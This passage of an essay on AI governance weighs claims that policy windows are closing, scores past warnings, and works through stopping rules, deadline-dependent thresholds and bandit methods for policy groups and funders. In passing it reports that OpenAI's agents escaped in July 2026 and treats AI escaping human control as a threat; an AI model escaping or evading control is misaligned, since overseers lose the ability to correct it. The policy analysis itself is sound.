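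Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, "within the next year." In effect, this sets a new deadline of November 2027 for a looser version of the request. AFP judged that international regulation looked unrealistic while the United States and China competed for the lead. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that the summit's formal call to action urged more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries.

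### OpenAI's open window

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that policymakers had a closing window to set up durable safeguards before AI outpaced the institutions meant to govern it. Lehane asked Congress to pass mandatory national requirements before it adjourned, saying that a first step would be imperfect but waiting too long was the greater risk.

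The federal window was hardly open by Kingdon's test. Six days later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found several bipartisan bills but no critical mass of support for any of them. Trump had called the issue a "hoax," and House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the industry could regulate itself. Everett and Gold report that Senator John Kennedy called passing an AI bill impossible before the midterm elections and probably impossible in the session after them.

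The elections then changed who would control Congress. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) predicts a sharp turn in January 2027 from a Congress that mostly promoted AI development. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) describes Senate Democrats debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the new session. Lehane wanted lawmakers to act by the end of the year, but the window in Congress looks wider after that, even though a president who opposes restrictions can still veto what Congress passes.

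Lehane's other claim, that AI may outgrow the institutions that govern it, does not depend on the congressional calendar, and nothing since September has refuted it.

### Scoring the claims

The table scores each claim by what its authors asked for. "Reopened" means that governments or companies later took up the same request or a narrower version of it.

| Claim | Request | Deadline | What followed | Score |
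|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck committee, 1945 | International control of nuclear weapons | 3 to 4 years | Soviet test in 1949, narrower treaties later | Missed but reopened |
| Autonomous weapons letters, 2015 and 2017 | A ban | None named | No ban after ten years of debate | Missed |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause | Immediately | No pause, then calls for a slowdown in 2026 | Missed but reopened |
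| Push for SB 1047, 2023–24 | A binding state safety law | None named | A veto, then the weaker SB 53 | Missed but reopened |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Targeted regulation, federal if possible | April 2026 | Two state laws in time, no federal law | Met by states; missed by Congress but reopened |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | An enforceable international agreement | December 31, 2026 | None by early December | Not yet scorable, almost certainly a miss |
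| OpenAI, September 2026 | A federal safety law | Before Congress adjourns | Three proposals, no law | Not yet scorable |

Only Anthropic's claim led to anything like the requested result by the stated date, and only through Anthropic's second choice. In four of the five claims with an outcome, the window later reopened in some form.

In the policy group's earlier example, endorsing the law at once and waiting for the 80% study were each worth 0.2, given an even chance that the window would close first. The group assumed that a closed window would never reopen. If it had a 40% chance of reopening in time, waiting would be worth 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the group should wait.

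But a window has to reopen soon enough to be useful. California's took a year to reopen. About sixteen months passed between January 2025, when Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety, and the new order on AI security. Calls for a slowdown took three and a half years to return, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than two decades after Franck's committee wrote its report. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 has time for the shorter waits at most.

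The record is also too small to show how often a closing is final. One final closing in five cases suggests a rate of 20%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 72%. Even that range assumes that the cases are independent and randomly sampled, which they are not. The Future of Life Institute organized both the 2015 and 2023 letters, and Musk signed the letters of 2015, 2017 and 2023. All seven claims are famous, so the sample leaves out forgotten ones, including warnings that officials acted on in time. A stricter rule that treated SB 53 and SB 1047 as different requests would also change the scores, by recording a plain miss.

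A deeper problem is that such a table could never include the worst kind of closing, AI escaping human control, because nobody would then be able to check whether the warning was right. A run of false alarms is therefore weak evidence about that danger, although it is reasonable evidence about how legislatures behave.

### Whether advocates moved too early

Leicht, who worked as a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, argued in December 2024 that the window during the first push had been too small for advocates' ambitions, and that trying to force binding rules through it may have hurt their later chances. That lesson would have supported waiting longer.

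Part of his argument is that calling for strict rules on systems that did not yet exist hurt advocates' credibility. To justify the rules, they had to describe vividly what might go wrong. Policy organizations usually hedged, but the hedges got lost in short meetings and press coverage. His example is AI-assisted pathogen design, which caught policymakers' attention and left some of them with an exaggerated sense of urgency. Advocates lost credibility when evidence later suggested that the current risk was limited.

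He also thought such rules are inherently unpopular, because companies bear the paperwork immediately while the benefits come later and are invisible. Last, the fight over SB 1047 gave its opponents practice. Many academics and smaller companies kept opposing the bill even after its backers made substantial concessions, and he expected them to reassemble faster and argue better next time. He preferred institutions such as the AI Safety Institutes in Britain and the United States, which drew little opposition and would have credibility when the next window opened.

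Leicht stated where his argument is weakest. He wrote that if advocates believed the first window was their only chance, they should have pushed harder. His view also assumes that AI becomes dangerous fairly smoothly, so that visible warnings come before a catastrophe. He acknowledged that serious scholars disagree and that his argument is less persuasive if they are right.

Later events support parts of this. The opponents regrouped, first behind the House's ten-year ban on enforcing state laws and then behind Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The state laws that passed at first required little of companies, mainly publishing documents and reporting incidents, which fits his point about costs. A better moment also came, when the incidents of 2026 made the risks tangible.

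His prediction about damage to later efforts looks weaker. The same senator's SB 53 passed ten months after his essay, partly because of the first bill's veto. In Kingdon's terms, the failed push helped get a proposal ready. The opposition also split. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but Lehane lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law among the measures the company has supported. In September it backed four more California bills, including some it had not endorsed before, and attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities.

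It is hard to test whether advocates have lost credibility. Trump's "hoax" remark and Johnson's remark that the industry's fears were overstated might look like signs that they have. But Johnson's stated objection to a moratorium was that the United States would lose its edge over China, and he would presumably have said so whatever advocates had claimed in 2023. The administration's change of tone after Mythos suggests that old warnings had not stopped officials from responding to new evidence.

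Leicht's preferred alternative also had mixed results. The Trump administration kept the US AI Safety Institute but renamed it in June 2025 and narrowed its mission. Leicht had warned that the institute was vulnerable because Biden's executive order had tied it to a contested policy.

People who think the early push was right can also point to lead times. Laws passed after the warnings arrive take effect later still. Illinois audits start in 2028, and the SAFE AI Act has its own long phase-in. SB 1047's audits would have been running when OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. No one knows whether an auditor would have caught the problem, but the better political moment left less time to act. The dispute therefore depends on timelines. For someone who expects transformative AI in the late 2030s, Leicht's patience does little harm. If it arrives in 2028, the early and clumsy attempt may have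 been the only one that could have taken effect in time.

### Questions to put to a new claim

A planner who hears that a window is closing should ask what is closing. In his post, Lehane asks Congress to act before it adjourns and also warns that AI may outpace the institutions that govern it. These are different windows and call for different responses. The planner should also check whether the stated date is when the window closes or only the speaker's target. The red lines call, for example, gives a target date.

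The next question is what would close the window. A legislature's adjournment closes it on a known day, but members can reintroduce their bills a few weeks later. An election may close a window for two years or open a wider one. Deployed weapons and published model weights are very hard to take back. A claim that doesn't identify a mechanism deserves little weight, because it gives a planner no basis for estimating the hazard rate or the chance that the window will reopen.

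Someone usually gains from the claim that a window is closing, and it helps to know who. In June 2026 a now-or-never argument favored people who wanted to override state laws. Bullock thought the Great American AI Act was the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but that its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good as written. Congress did not pass it. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have added a power to block unsafe models but still overrode state laws. The December proposals have the blocking power and leave stronger state laws in place. A group that had endorsed the June draft for fear of missing its chance would have put its reputation behind a worse text than the December proposals. Having an interest in a claim does not make it false, though, and people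 who deny that any window is closing have interests too. According to AFP, the heads of Nvidia and Meta want development to continue at full speed.

Finally, the planner should ask what would show the claim to be wrong, and by when. If Anthropic meant that governments could no longer pass useful preventive rules after April 2026, the Illinois law counts against it. If it meant that the first serious cyber risks would arrive before the rules did, events support it. Writing down the test before the date stops either side from later choosing whichever interpretation suits it.

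Suppose a coalition now tells the policy group that it must endorse a bill before Congress adjourns in January, when this Congress's bills would lapse. The coalition's members may gain from an early endorsement, because it would make their preferred text the starting point in the new session. If senators reintroduce a comparable bill and hold a hearing on it by March, the claim that the window was closing was false. This seems likely, since the incoming majority says it wants to move quickly, so the group has little reason to decide before March 1, the date it had set.

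The group would have more reason to hurry if someone showed that the other window was closing. Every month a law is late delays its phase-in by a month, and the forecasts the AI Futures Project revised in November leave few months to spare.

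## A stopping rule for an uncertain plan and an uncertain deadline

The policy group planned to endorse the testing law once it was 75% sure that the law would help, to decline if its confidence fell below 40%, and otherwise to act on its best guess on March 1. It chose those figures without a calculation. The right figures depend on how much harm a bad law would do, how reliable the next study is, and whether there will still be time to act when the study ends.

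### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald published the basic method in 1945, after developing it for wartime inspection of military supplies. Inspectors had been deciding in advance how many items to examine. Wald's method let them check the evidence after every item and stop as soon as it was strong enough to accept or reject the batch.

Suppose a group has no idea whether a plan is good, so the odds are 1 to 1, and each finding is right 75% of the time. A favorable finding is three times as likely if the plan is good as if it is bad, so it triples the odds, and an unfavorable one divides them by three. One favorable finding takes the group from 50% to 75%, and a second takes it to 90%. An unfavorable third finding would take it back to 75%.

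If the group sets its thresholds at 90% and 10%, it stops when one kind of finding outnumbers the other by two. It will need 3.2 findings on average and will be wrong one time in ten. Thresholds of about 96% and 4% would reduce the error rate to one in 28, but the group would need 5.6 findings on average. These figures hold only if the findings are independent. Two reports that rely on the same data count as little more than one.

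In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates as Wald's needs fewer observations on average. Wald's thresholds stay fixed because nothing in his problem changes with time. A group that is 80% confident has the same prospects in its tenth month of study as in its first, unless it faces a deadline.

### One study and one deadline

Suppose a plan is worth +100 if it is good and −100 if it is bad, and doing nothing is worth 0. A one-year study gives the right answer 75% of the time and costs nothing except the year. The window survives the year with probability *s*. If the group's confidence that the plan is good is *p*, acting now is worth

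100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 100.

If the group studies first, it acts only after a favorable answer. A good plan gets a favorable answer 75% of the time and a bad plan gets one 25% of the time, so studying first is worth

*s* × [75*p* − 25(1 − *p*)] = *s*(100*p* − 25).

These formulas apply when *p* is between 25% and 75%, the range in which the study can change the choice. Below 25%, the group would be less than 50% confident even after a favorable answer, so it would not act. Above 75%, it would be more than 50% confident even after an unfavorable answer, so it would act.

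Acting now and studying first are equally good when

*p* = (100 − 25*s*) / (200 − 100*s*).

A group should act once its confidence in its plan passes a threshold. The threshold is 75% if the window is certain to survive, and it falls to 50% as the window's chance of surviving falls to zero. A group that is 65% confident should study if the window has a 90% chance of surviving, because studying is worth 36 and acting now is worth 30. If the chance is only 50%, studying is worth 20, so the group should act.

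Some mistakes do much more harm than success would do good. If a bad plan is worth −300, acting now is worth 400*p* − 300, studying first is worth *s*(150*p* − 75), and the threshold for acting now is (300 − 75*s*) / (400 − 150*s*).

| Chance that the window survives the study | Threshold if a bad plan costs 100 | Threshold if a bad plan costs 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 70% | 88% |
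| 50% | 58% | 81% |
| 0% | 50% | 75% |

The bottom row gives the break-even point, the confidence at which acting and doing nothing are worth the same. A deadline lowers the threshold toward this point but never below it. A group that is 45% confident in the first plan would lose 10 on average by acting and nothing by letting the window close. An approaching deadline is therefore a reason to stop studying, but it does not justify a plan that is more likely to do harm than good.

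The threshold also depends on the study's accuracy, and it equals that accuracy when gains and harms are equal and there is no risk of the window closing during the study.

### What the calculation means for the group's own rule

The policy group's 75% threshold is correct if the law could do as much harm as good, the work the group plans to do by March 1 is 75% reliable, and the window is certain to stay open until then. The last condition is slightly too optimistic. If an intelligence explosion would close the window, and the risk of one is spread evenly over the two years before 2029, the threshold for a three-month study is about 71% at a total risk of 50%, the low end of Kokotajlo's estimate, and 74% on Erdil's estimate. For a one-year study, the thresholds are 64% and 70%. Two people who disagree sharply about timelines can therefore use almost the same threshold.

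The 40% figure is harder to justify. With a free study, the group should keep investigating until its confidence falls to 25%, because until then a favorable answer could still make the law worth endorsing. If staff time makes the study cost 15 on the same scale, the lower threshold rises to 40%, but the upper one falls to 60%. So if the window is certain to stay open and the law could do as much harm as good, no study cost produces thresholds of 75% and 40%. Those thresholds would fit if the law could do twice as much harm as good, the study were free, and the window had a 57% chance of staying open. A group that chooses thresholds by feel can work backward like this to find its implicit assumptions and check whether it believes them.

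The calculation compares only two options. A group choosing among several laws, or able to take a partial step such as commenting on a draft, has more to compare.

### When doing nothing is also harmful

So far, doing nothing has been worth 0, but someone who expects a disaster without regulation will value it lower. Suppose it is worth −50, while the plan is still worth +100 or −100. Acting now then beats doing nothing whenever *p* is above 25%, down from 50%. With the 75% study, the threshold for acting now is 50% if the window is certain to stay open, 44% if it has a 90% chance of staying open, 32% if it has a 50% chance, and 25% if it is about to close.

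The deadline still lowers the threshold only as far as the break-even point, but that point has moved. Two people with the same confidence in a law, the same timelines and the same study may disagree about whether to endorse the law because one thinks the status quo is much more dangerous than the other does.

Only harm that the plan could prevent affects the threshold. A disaster that would happen with or without the plan lowers the value of acting and of doing nothing by the same amount, so the threshold doesn't change. People who say that something must be done often overlook this and treat evidence that the situation is bad as evidence for a particular proposal.

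### Thresholds that close in before a deadline

Real investigations rarely consist of one study. Suppose the group can run one free 75% study a year and the window will certainly stay open until a known date. With three studies left, more study is useful unless the group is at least 96% confident, because three unfavorable answers in a row could still reverse its choice. The threshold falls to 90% with two studies left, 75% with one left, and 50% at the deadline. Over the same period, the lower threshold rises from 4% to 10%, 25% and 50%.

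Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, proved a general version of this for deadlines whose dates are unknown. They were interested in experiments in which people or animals watch a noisy signal and must say which of two things it shows. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, a small amount *c* for each period of delay, and *d* for missing the deadline. The decider knows the probability distribution of the deadline, but learns the date only when it arrives. The aim is to minimize the expected total penalty.

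The proof compares the expected loss from answering now with the expected loss from continuing, at every level of confidence. The expected loss from answering now is the chance of being wrong plus the loss from time already spent. Plotted against confidence, it looks like a tent, lowest when the decider is certain either way and highest at 50%. The expected loss from continuing forms an arch. The arch is above the tent at both ends, because someone who is already certain has nothing to learn and would still lose time and risk the deadline. Such an arch either crosses the tent twice or stays above it. If it crosses, the crossings are the two thresholds, and continuing is better between them.

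Frazier and Yu then compare costs at the same level of confidence on two successive dates. Answering one period later costs exactly *c* more. Continuing one period later costs at least *c* more, because the deadline is now at least as urgent, and they show that replacing any deadline with a less urgent one never raises the cost of the best strategy. So as time passes, the arch (the cost of continuing) never falls relative to the tent (the cost of answering), and the crossings either stay where they are or move toward each other.

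They also computed the thresholds for a coin that lands heads either 45% or 55% of the time, with a deadline that arrives after 40 flips on average. When they made the deadline's date more uncertain but kept the average the same, the thresholds moved together sooner, because the deadline might now come early. A larger penalty for missing the deadline also made the thresholds move together sooner, but the shift was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the penalty, so making a missed deadline ten times as bad calls for only a somewhat earlier decision.

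The theorem has two conditions. First, the penalty for missing the deadline must be at least half the penalty for a wrong answer. A pure guess is wrong half the time, so its average penalty is half that of a wrong answer. If missing the deadline carried a smaller penalty than that, an undecided person might prefer to let time run out, and the thresholds could move apart. Second, the hazard rate must not fall over time. Known dates, bell-shaped distributions and constant hazards satisfy this condition. A distribution with two peaks does not, for example when a window may close at an election but will stay open for years if it survives the election.

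The policy group's problem differs from Frazier and Yu's in one respect. They assume that missing the deadline carries the same penalty whichever answer is true, whereas the group loses nothing by missing its chance to endorse a bad law. If the window closes, the result is the same as if the group had declined. So a deadline gives the group no reason to reject the law sooner, and if study carries no penalty of its own, only the upper threshold, the one for endorsing, falls.

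### A hazard that stays level or falls

A constant hazard satisfies Frazier and Yu's condition, but the thresholds then do not move. If a window has a 10% chance of closing every year, a group whose window is still open in 2030 faces the same odds of closure in the years ahead as it did in 2027. Frazier and Yu also argue that the thresholds eventually meet, but their argument requires the chance of the deadline arriving in the next period to approach certainty, and under a constant hazard that chance never changes.

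Suppose the group in the earlier example can run a free 75% study every year while the window stays open, and the plan is worth +100 or −100. The group should act once its confidence reaches the threshold where acting now is worth as much as running one more study and then following the same rule. If the window has a 90% chance of staying open each year, that threshold is 81% in every year. With an 80% chance it is 72%, and with a 50% chance it is 59%.

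When only one study was possible, the thresholds for the same three cases were 70%, 67% and 58%. A group that can keep learning should require more confidence before it commits, and the difference is largest when the window is unlikely to close. If the window were certain to stay open and studying had no downside, the group would never have a reason to stop.

Now suppose the hazard falls over time. The window has a 50% chance of closing this year and, if it stays open, a 10% chance of closing in each later year. This is roughly the outlook of someone who thinks 2027 is the dangerous year and expects slower progress if the window is still open afterward. The confidence needed to act is 61% this year and 81% next year. A group that is 70% confident now should therefore act, but a group that is 70% confident a year from now, with the window still open, should keep studying.

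Camboni and Durandard (2024), in *Under Pressure*, prove this pattern for a wide class of problems. The thresholds narrow when the chance that a deadline arrives rises over time, and widen when it falls. The result holds if missing the deadline is no better than acting on what the decider already believes. It reverses if the deadline brings the right answer in time to use it, because a rising chance of the deadline is then a reason to hold out for more confidence.

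Long-tailed forecasts of AI's arrival have a level or falling hazard. Kokotajlo's March forecast implied a yearly hazard rate for this presidential term and for each of the next two. If each rate were to last, the thresholds in the example would be 80%, 76% and 81%. A planner with that forecast has almost no reason to lower the threshold just because another year has passed, but a new forecast is a good reason to change it. Anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November revisions should use a lower threshold for the coming year than they would have used in August.

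Camboni and Durandard find that thresholds also depend on the pace of learning, narrowing when it slows and widening when it speeds up. They show that learning always slows eventually if the unknown quantity has more than two possible values, as the effect of a law surely does. The early evidence settles the easy part of the question, and later evidence moves confidence less. So a group that has studied for three years may be right to accept less confidence than it wanted at the start, even under a constant hazard.

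A different approach keeps the standard of proof fixed. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) studies tests in which a verdict loses value the later it comes. The tester bets imaginary money against a claim and rejects the claim once the money has grown, for example, twentyfold. This keeps the chance of rejecting a true claim at or below 5%, however long the test lasts. The deadline affects only how the tester bets. When the verdict loses value at a constant rate, which is mathematically the same as a constant hazard, placing the same kind of bet every time is a good approximation to the best strategy. This approach suits someone who has promised others a fixed standard of evidence. The policy group has made no such promise, and a fixed 5% standard would make it miss out on good laws whenever time was short.

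### Opportunities that disappear sooner when they are good

All the calculations so far assume that the window closes at the same rate whether the plan is good or bad. Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues (2026), in *Grab It Before It's Gone*, drop this assumption. In their model, someone watches a noisy signal of whether a reward is positive or negative and can claim the reward at any time until it vanishes. For example, a company interviews a job applicant who may accept another offer first. Strong applicants get other offers sooner, so the model requires good rewards to vanish at least as fast, proportionally, as bad ones. The stopping rule has only an upper threshold, for claiming the reward, because watching costs nothing and rejecting early gains nothing.

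In one of their numerical examples, a strong applicant is worth +1 to the company and a weak one −1, and interviews can last up to one unit of time. By the end, 37% of strong applicants and 67% of weak ones would still be available. At the start, the company breaks even by hiring someone it thinks is 50% likely to be strong. At the end, it breaks even only if the interviews alone suggest 65%, because nobody else has hired the applicant, and that evidence of weakness lowers the estimate to 50%.

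In this example the threshold rises for most of the period and then drops steeply to its final value. Campbell and colleagues get quite different shapes from other assumptions. If the availability of strong applicants declines linearly and that of weak ones exponentially, at nearly the same initial rate, the threshold falls throughout. If many weak applicants disappear at two particular moments and many strong ones at a moment in between, the threshold falls sharply, jumps up and then falls sharply again. Making a bad hire less harmful lowers the threshold on average, but making a good hire more valuable does not always do so, because in their model the larger gap between good and bad hires also makes the signal clearer, so watching for longer can be worthwhile.

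They do find that the threshold never rises if three conditions hold: the hazard for bad rewards never falls, the amount by which the hazard for good rewards exceeds it never shrinks, and some rewards of each kind would last to the end. This result requires measuring the threshold in a way that allows for the different rates of disappearance and the sizes of the gain and the loss. In the first hiring example, this means counting the applicant's continued availability as evidence. Their other main condition, that the hazard for bad rewards is always above zero, ensures that the threshold moves without jumps and ends at the break-even point. If good and bad rewards vanish at the same rate, the adjustment is unnecessary and the ordinary threshold behaves as it does in Frazier and Yu's theorem.

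The best new organizations tend to find money quickly, so a funder of AI safety work should be more doubtful of a proposal that has sought support for a year than its contents alone would suggest. The funder should make that adjustment before comparing its confidence with any threshold. The direction of the adjustment is less clear for legislation. A strong bill may attract early opponents who kill it, so a bill that survives is more likely to be weak. But a bad bill may also die quickly because experts object to it, and Campbell and colleagues' model does not cover cases where bad opportunities vanish faster.

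### Whether the known measures are enough to act on

Some people think that AI safety passed its threshold long ago. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a mid-2026 post by the head of the French Center for AI Safety, argues that "we already know enough to act" and that finding more safety measures would not change what to do, because companies and governments leave known ones unused. One unused measure is mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, which could stop someone from ordering the genes of a dangerous virus. The post also cites SaferAI's ratings of companies' risk management. The best company, Anthropic, scored 35%, and a company that combined the best practices of all its competitors would score 59%.

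The post estimates that US work on AI governance has 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and it recommends moving people toward advocacy. Its writer discloses a conflict of interest, because the French Center for AI Safety does advocacy, and expects that some of the post's claims will not hold up on reflection.

Under the stopping rule, this amounts to claiming that more study can no longer change the choice. That is probably right for measures that do little harm if they fail. Suppose a measure such as incident reporting is worth +100 if it works and −20 if it is only a burden. It breaks even at 17% confidence, and if the window has a 90% chance of surviving a year's study, the threshold for acting now is 32%. Someone who is only 40% confident in the measure should therefore push for it now. With a harm of −300 the threshold was 88%, and few people can claim that much confidence in a whole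 regulatory regime that would be hard to repeal. The post's argument therefore supports low-harm measures much better than it supports such a regime.

Commenters objected that the known measures may not suffice. One doubted that current best practices would cover most of the problem. SaferAI's figures give this objection some support, since even a company that copied every competitor's best practice would fall well short of a full score. The post quotes AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris as saying there are about 40 helpful things to do, "none of which seem that hard." Another commenter recalled, without being sure, that Shlegeris had meant AI near human level, not superintelligence.

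The writer replied that the claim concerned risks from current and near-term systems, and that companies and governments would have to apply the measures to find out whether they are enough. Only incident reports and outside evaluations would show when existing methods start to fail.

The objection matters more when a failed measure would do more harm. An insufficient measure still does some good, so insufficiency alone reduces the benefit but doesn't cause harm. If the benefit of the plan worth +100 or −100 falls to +20, the break-even point rises from 50% to 83%, and a group that was right to act at 75% should now decline. If the possible harm is also only 20, the break-even point stays at 50%. The objection is therefore strong against a lasting regime that would do a lot of harm if it failed, and weak against a measure that would do little harm and that governments can drop later.

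Another commenter expected future AI systems to keep learning after release, which would change how evaluators have to measure danger, and suspected that campaigning for tests that cannot handle such systems might do more harm than good. The head of the French center agreed that continual learning would probably break many of today's tests, but replied that risk management includes detecting when methods fail.

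That exchange leaves open the policy group's question of whether a testing law would improve the tests or entrench weak ones. Research on whether an agency can replace a failing test quickly enough could help the group decide, but adding a forty-first measure to the list would not. The post itself calls for studies that might prove its strategy wrong. If the group is 61% confident in the law and could get a 75% reliable answer to the replacement question by March 1, it should wait for the answer. If the best it can get is another general report on AI risk that is right 60% of the time, and the law's possible harm is no greater than its possible good, it should endorse the law this week.

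## How long to compare several options before backing one

The policy group's thresholds suit a choice between one plan and doing nothing. A funder of AI safety research instead has to choose among several research agendas that compete for the same money. The funder can try each with small grants before backing one heavily, and each grant both produces some research and shows how good the agenda is.

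Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit." A gambler has a limited number of plays, called the horizon, on several machines whose payoffs are unknown. Trying a machine to learn about it is exploring, and playing the one that looks best is exploiting.

### Why an early trial is worth more

Suppose a funder makes one grant a year. A familiar agenda produces a useful result half the time. There is a 40% chance that a new agenda always produces a useful result and a 60% chance that it never does, so the funder can tell which after one grant.

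If only one year is left, the funder should choose the familiar agenda, which has an expected 0.5 useful results against 0.4 for the new one. With ten years left, the funder should try the new agenda first. The trial still produces 0.1 fewer expected results in the year of the grant, but in each later year the funder can expect 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, because the funder either has an agenda that always works or goes back to the familiar one. That is a gain of 0.2 for every year after the trial. The trial's net value is therefore +1.7 with ten years left, +0.1 with two years left and −0.1 in the last year. These values differ only because of the time left to use the trial's result.

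### The Gittins index

With several unknown options, the calculation quickly becomes huge because the funder must consider every possible sequence of trials and results. The standard textbook, *Bandit Algorithms* (2020) by Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári, estimates that an exact solution for five options and 50 rounds involves about 100 billion cases, even if each trial can only succeed or fail.

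The statistician John Gittins found a shortcut in the 1970s. Suppose the chooser pays a fixed fee each time they use an option and may stop for good at any point. The option's Gittins index is the fee at which stopping at once and paying for at least one more round are equally good. Gittins proved that the best policy is always to use the option with the highest index. Each index depends only on that option's own record, so the chooser can assess the options separately.

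Suppose each year has a 10% chance of being the funder's last, so the program lasts ten years on average. The funder pays to try a new agenda that has a 40% chance of working, and continues only if it works. On average, that yields 0.4 × 10 = 4 useful results over 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 = 4.6 years of fees. The fair fee, or index, is therefore 4 / 4.6, or 0.87. The funder should try the new agenda before any familiar one that works less than 87% of the time, even though the new agenda's average payoff is only 0.4. If each year had a 50% chance of being the last, the index would be 0.57. Two funders who differ only on timelines could therefore disagree about whether to try the new agenda or stay with a familiar one that works 70% of the time.

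The theorem requires steady discounting, meaning each round counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (2026) explains that a chooser who doesn't know when the rounds will end can weight each round by the chance of reaching it. With a constant hazard rate, those weights shrink by the same fraction every round, as steady discounting requires. The index therefore suits a window that has the same chance of closing each year it remains open, as long as the closing date does not depend on which option is best.

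The argument fails when the end date is fixed. Under a constant hazard, the expected time left is always ten years, so an agenda set aside this year has the same index next year. With a fixed end date, an agenda loses value while it is set aside. The new agenda's fair fee is 0.87 with ten years left, 0.77 with five and 0.40 in the last year. Agendas lose value at different rates, so always choosing the highest index may no longer be the best policy. Lattimore and Szepesvári report that an index adjusted for the time left still performs well in practice.

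### Explore, then commit

Most organizations use a simpler method, trying each option an equal number of times and then spending the remaining time on the one with the best average result. Lattimore and Szepesvári call this explore-then-commit and work out how long the trial phase should be.

Suppose there are two options, and the results of each vary around its average with a standard deviation of 1. The two averages differ by *d*, and the horizon is *n* rounds. The regret is the total shortfall compared with using the better option throughout. If the chooser tries each option *m* times, the regret is at most about

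*m d* + *n d* e^(−*m d*²/4).

The first term is the cost of trying the worse option *m* times and losing *d* each time. The second is the cost of committing to the wrong option, which is at most *n d*, multiplied by an upper limit on the chance of doing so. More trials raise the first term and shrink the second. The total is smallest when

*m* = (4/*d*²) ln(*n d*²/4),

rounded up, with at least one trial of each option. The table gives the results for *d* = 0.5, a gap of half a standard deviation.

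| Horizon | Trials of each option | Share of the horizon spent on trials | Chance of backing the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rounds | 67 | 13% | 0.2% |
| 100 rounds | 30 | 60% | 3% |
| 20 rounds | 4 | 40% | 24% |

Shorter timelines call for fewer trials, but not always for a smaller share of the horizon. As the horizon shortens, the share spent on trials rises from 13% to 60% and then falls to 40% across the horizons compared. The peak over all horizons is about 74%, at 43 rounds. The share rises because telling two similar options apart takes a certain number of trials, which use up more of a shorter horizon. When the horizon is very short, the answer would come too late to be worth that many trials, and the chooser does better to run fewer and accept a one-in-four chance of picking the wrong option.

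The textbook counts are somewhat high because they minimize an upper limit on the regret. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) gives a sharper formula, which yields 39, 12 and 2 trials of each option at the same three horizons. Over 100 rounds, the expected regret is about 10 with 12 trials of each option and about 16 with 30. The share of rounds spent on trials is now 8%, 24% and 20%, so it still rises and then falls.

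Both formulas use *d*, which the chooser seldom knows. The chooser can instead keep alternating between the options until one has a large enough lead. In a rule that Garivier and colleagues analyze, the required lead after *m* trials of each option is √(4 ln(*n*/2*m*)/*m*). Over 100 rounds, that is 0.80 after 10 trials each, 0.33 after 25 and 0.15 after 40. A large difference ends the comparison early, and the required lead shrinks as the rounds run out.

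### What it costs never to look back

A group that commits for good has to be very sure first because it cannot correct a mistake, while a group that keeps adapting can favor the leading option early and return to the other if the leader disappoints. Garivier and colleagues proved that over a very long horizon, any rule that tests two options and then commits to one has at least twice the regret of the best adaptive rule, where regret is the total reward lost by not always choosing the better option. Their example is a company that tests two website layouts for part of the month and then shows the winner for the rest of it. The proof assumes that the company shows both layouts equally often during the test.

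They also compared rules for a chooser who knows the size of the gap. Fixing the number of trials in advance leads to eight times the regret of the best adaptive rule. Stopping once the evidence is strong enough, as in Wald's test, reduces that to twice the regret, and the remaining factor of two comes from committing permanently.

Committing to one option can work well over short horizons. In simulations by Garivier and colleagues with a gap of 0.2, a rule that committed once the evidence was strong enough did very well at first. The adaptive rules overtook it only when *n d*², the number of rounds times the squared gap, was much larger than 10. It reaches 10 after 250 rounds for a gap of 0.2 and after 40 rounds for a gap of 0.5. A funder who expects to make 20 grants can therefore compare options, choose one and stop comparing without losing much.

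A funder with a longer horizon can remove most of the disadvantage by retesting the rejected option once. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a method with four stages. The chooser compares the options briefly, uses the apparent winner for a long time, tests the rejected option again, and then commits to whichever looks better. By the third stage the chooser knows the first winner's average accurately, so any remaining doubt is about the rejected option, which may have been unlucky in its first few trials. Jin and colleagues proved that this method matches the best adaptive rule over a long horizon, and that a version for two options needs only a small, fixed number of reviews. They had slow feedback in mind, as in clinical trials, where doctors cannot wait for one patient's outcome before treating the next. Grantmakers have the same difficulty and could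 apply the method by scheduling one serious second look at the runner-up after a year or two of backing the winner.

### When nobody knows the horizon

All of these trial counts depend on *n*. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) explains why. A chooser who knows the horizon can explore until the chance of being wrong is 1 in *n*. Even if a mistake lost a full unit in each of the *n* remaining rounds, the expected loss would be at most 1. A chooser who doesn't know *n* cannot tell how small the chance of being wrong needs to be.

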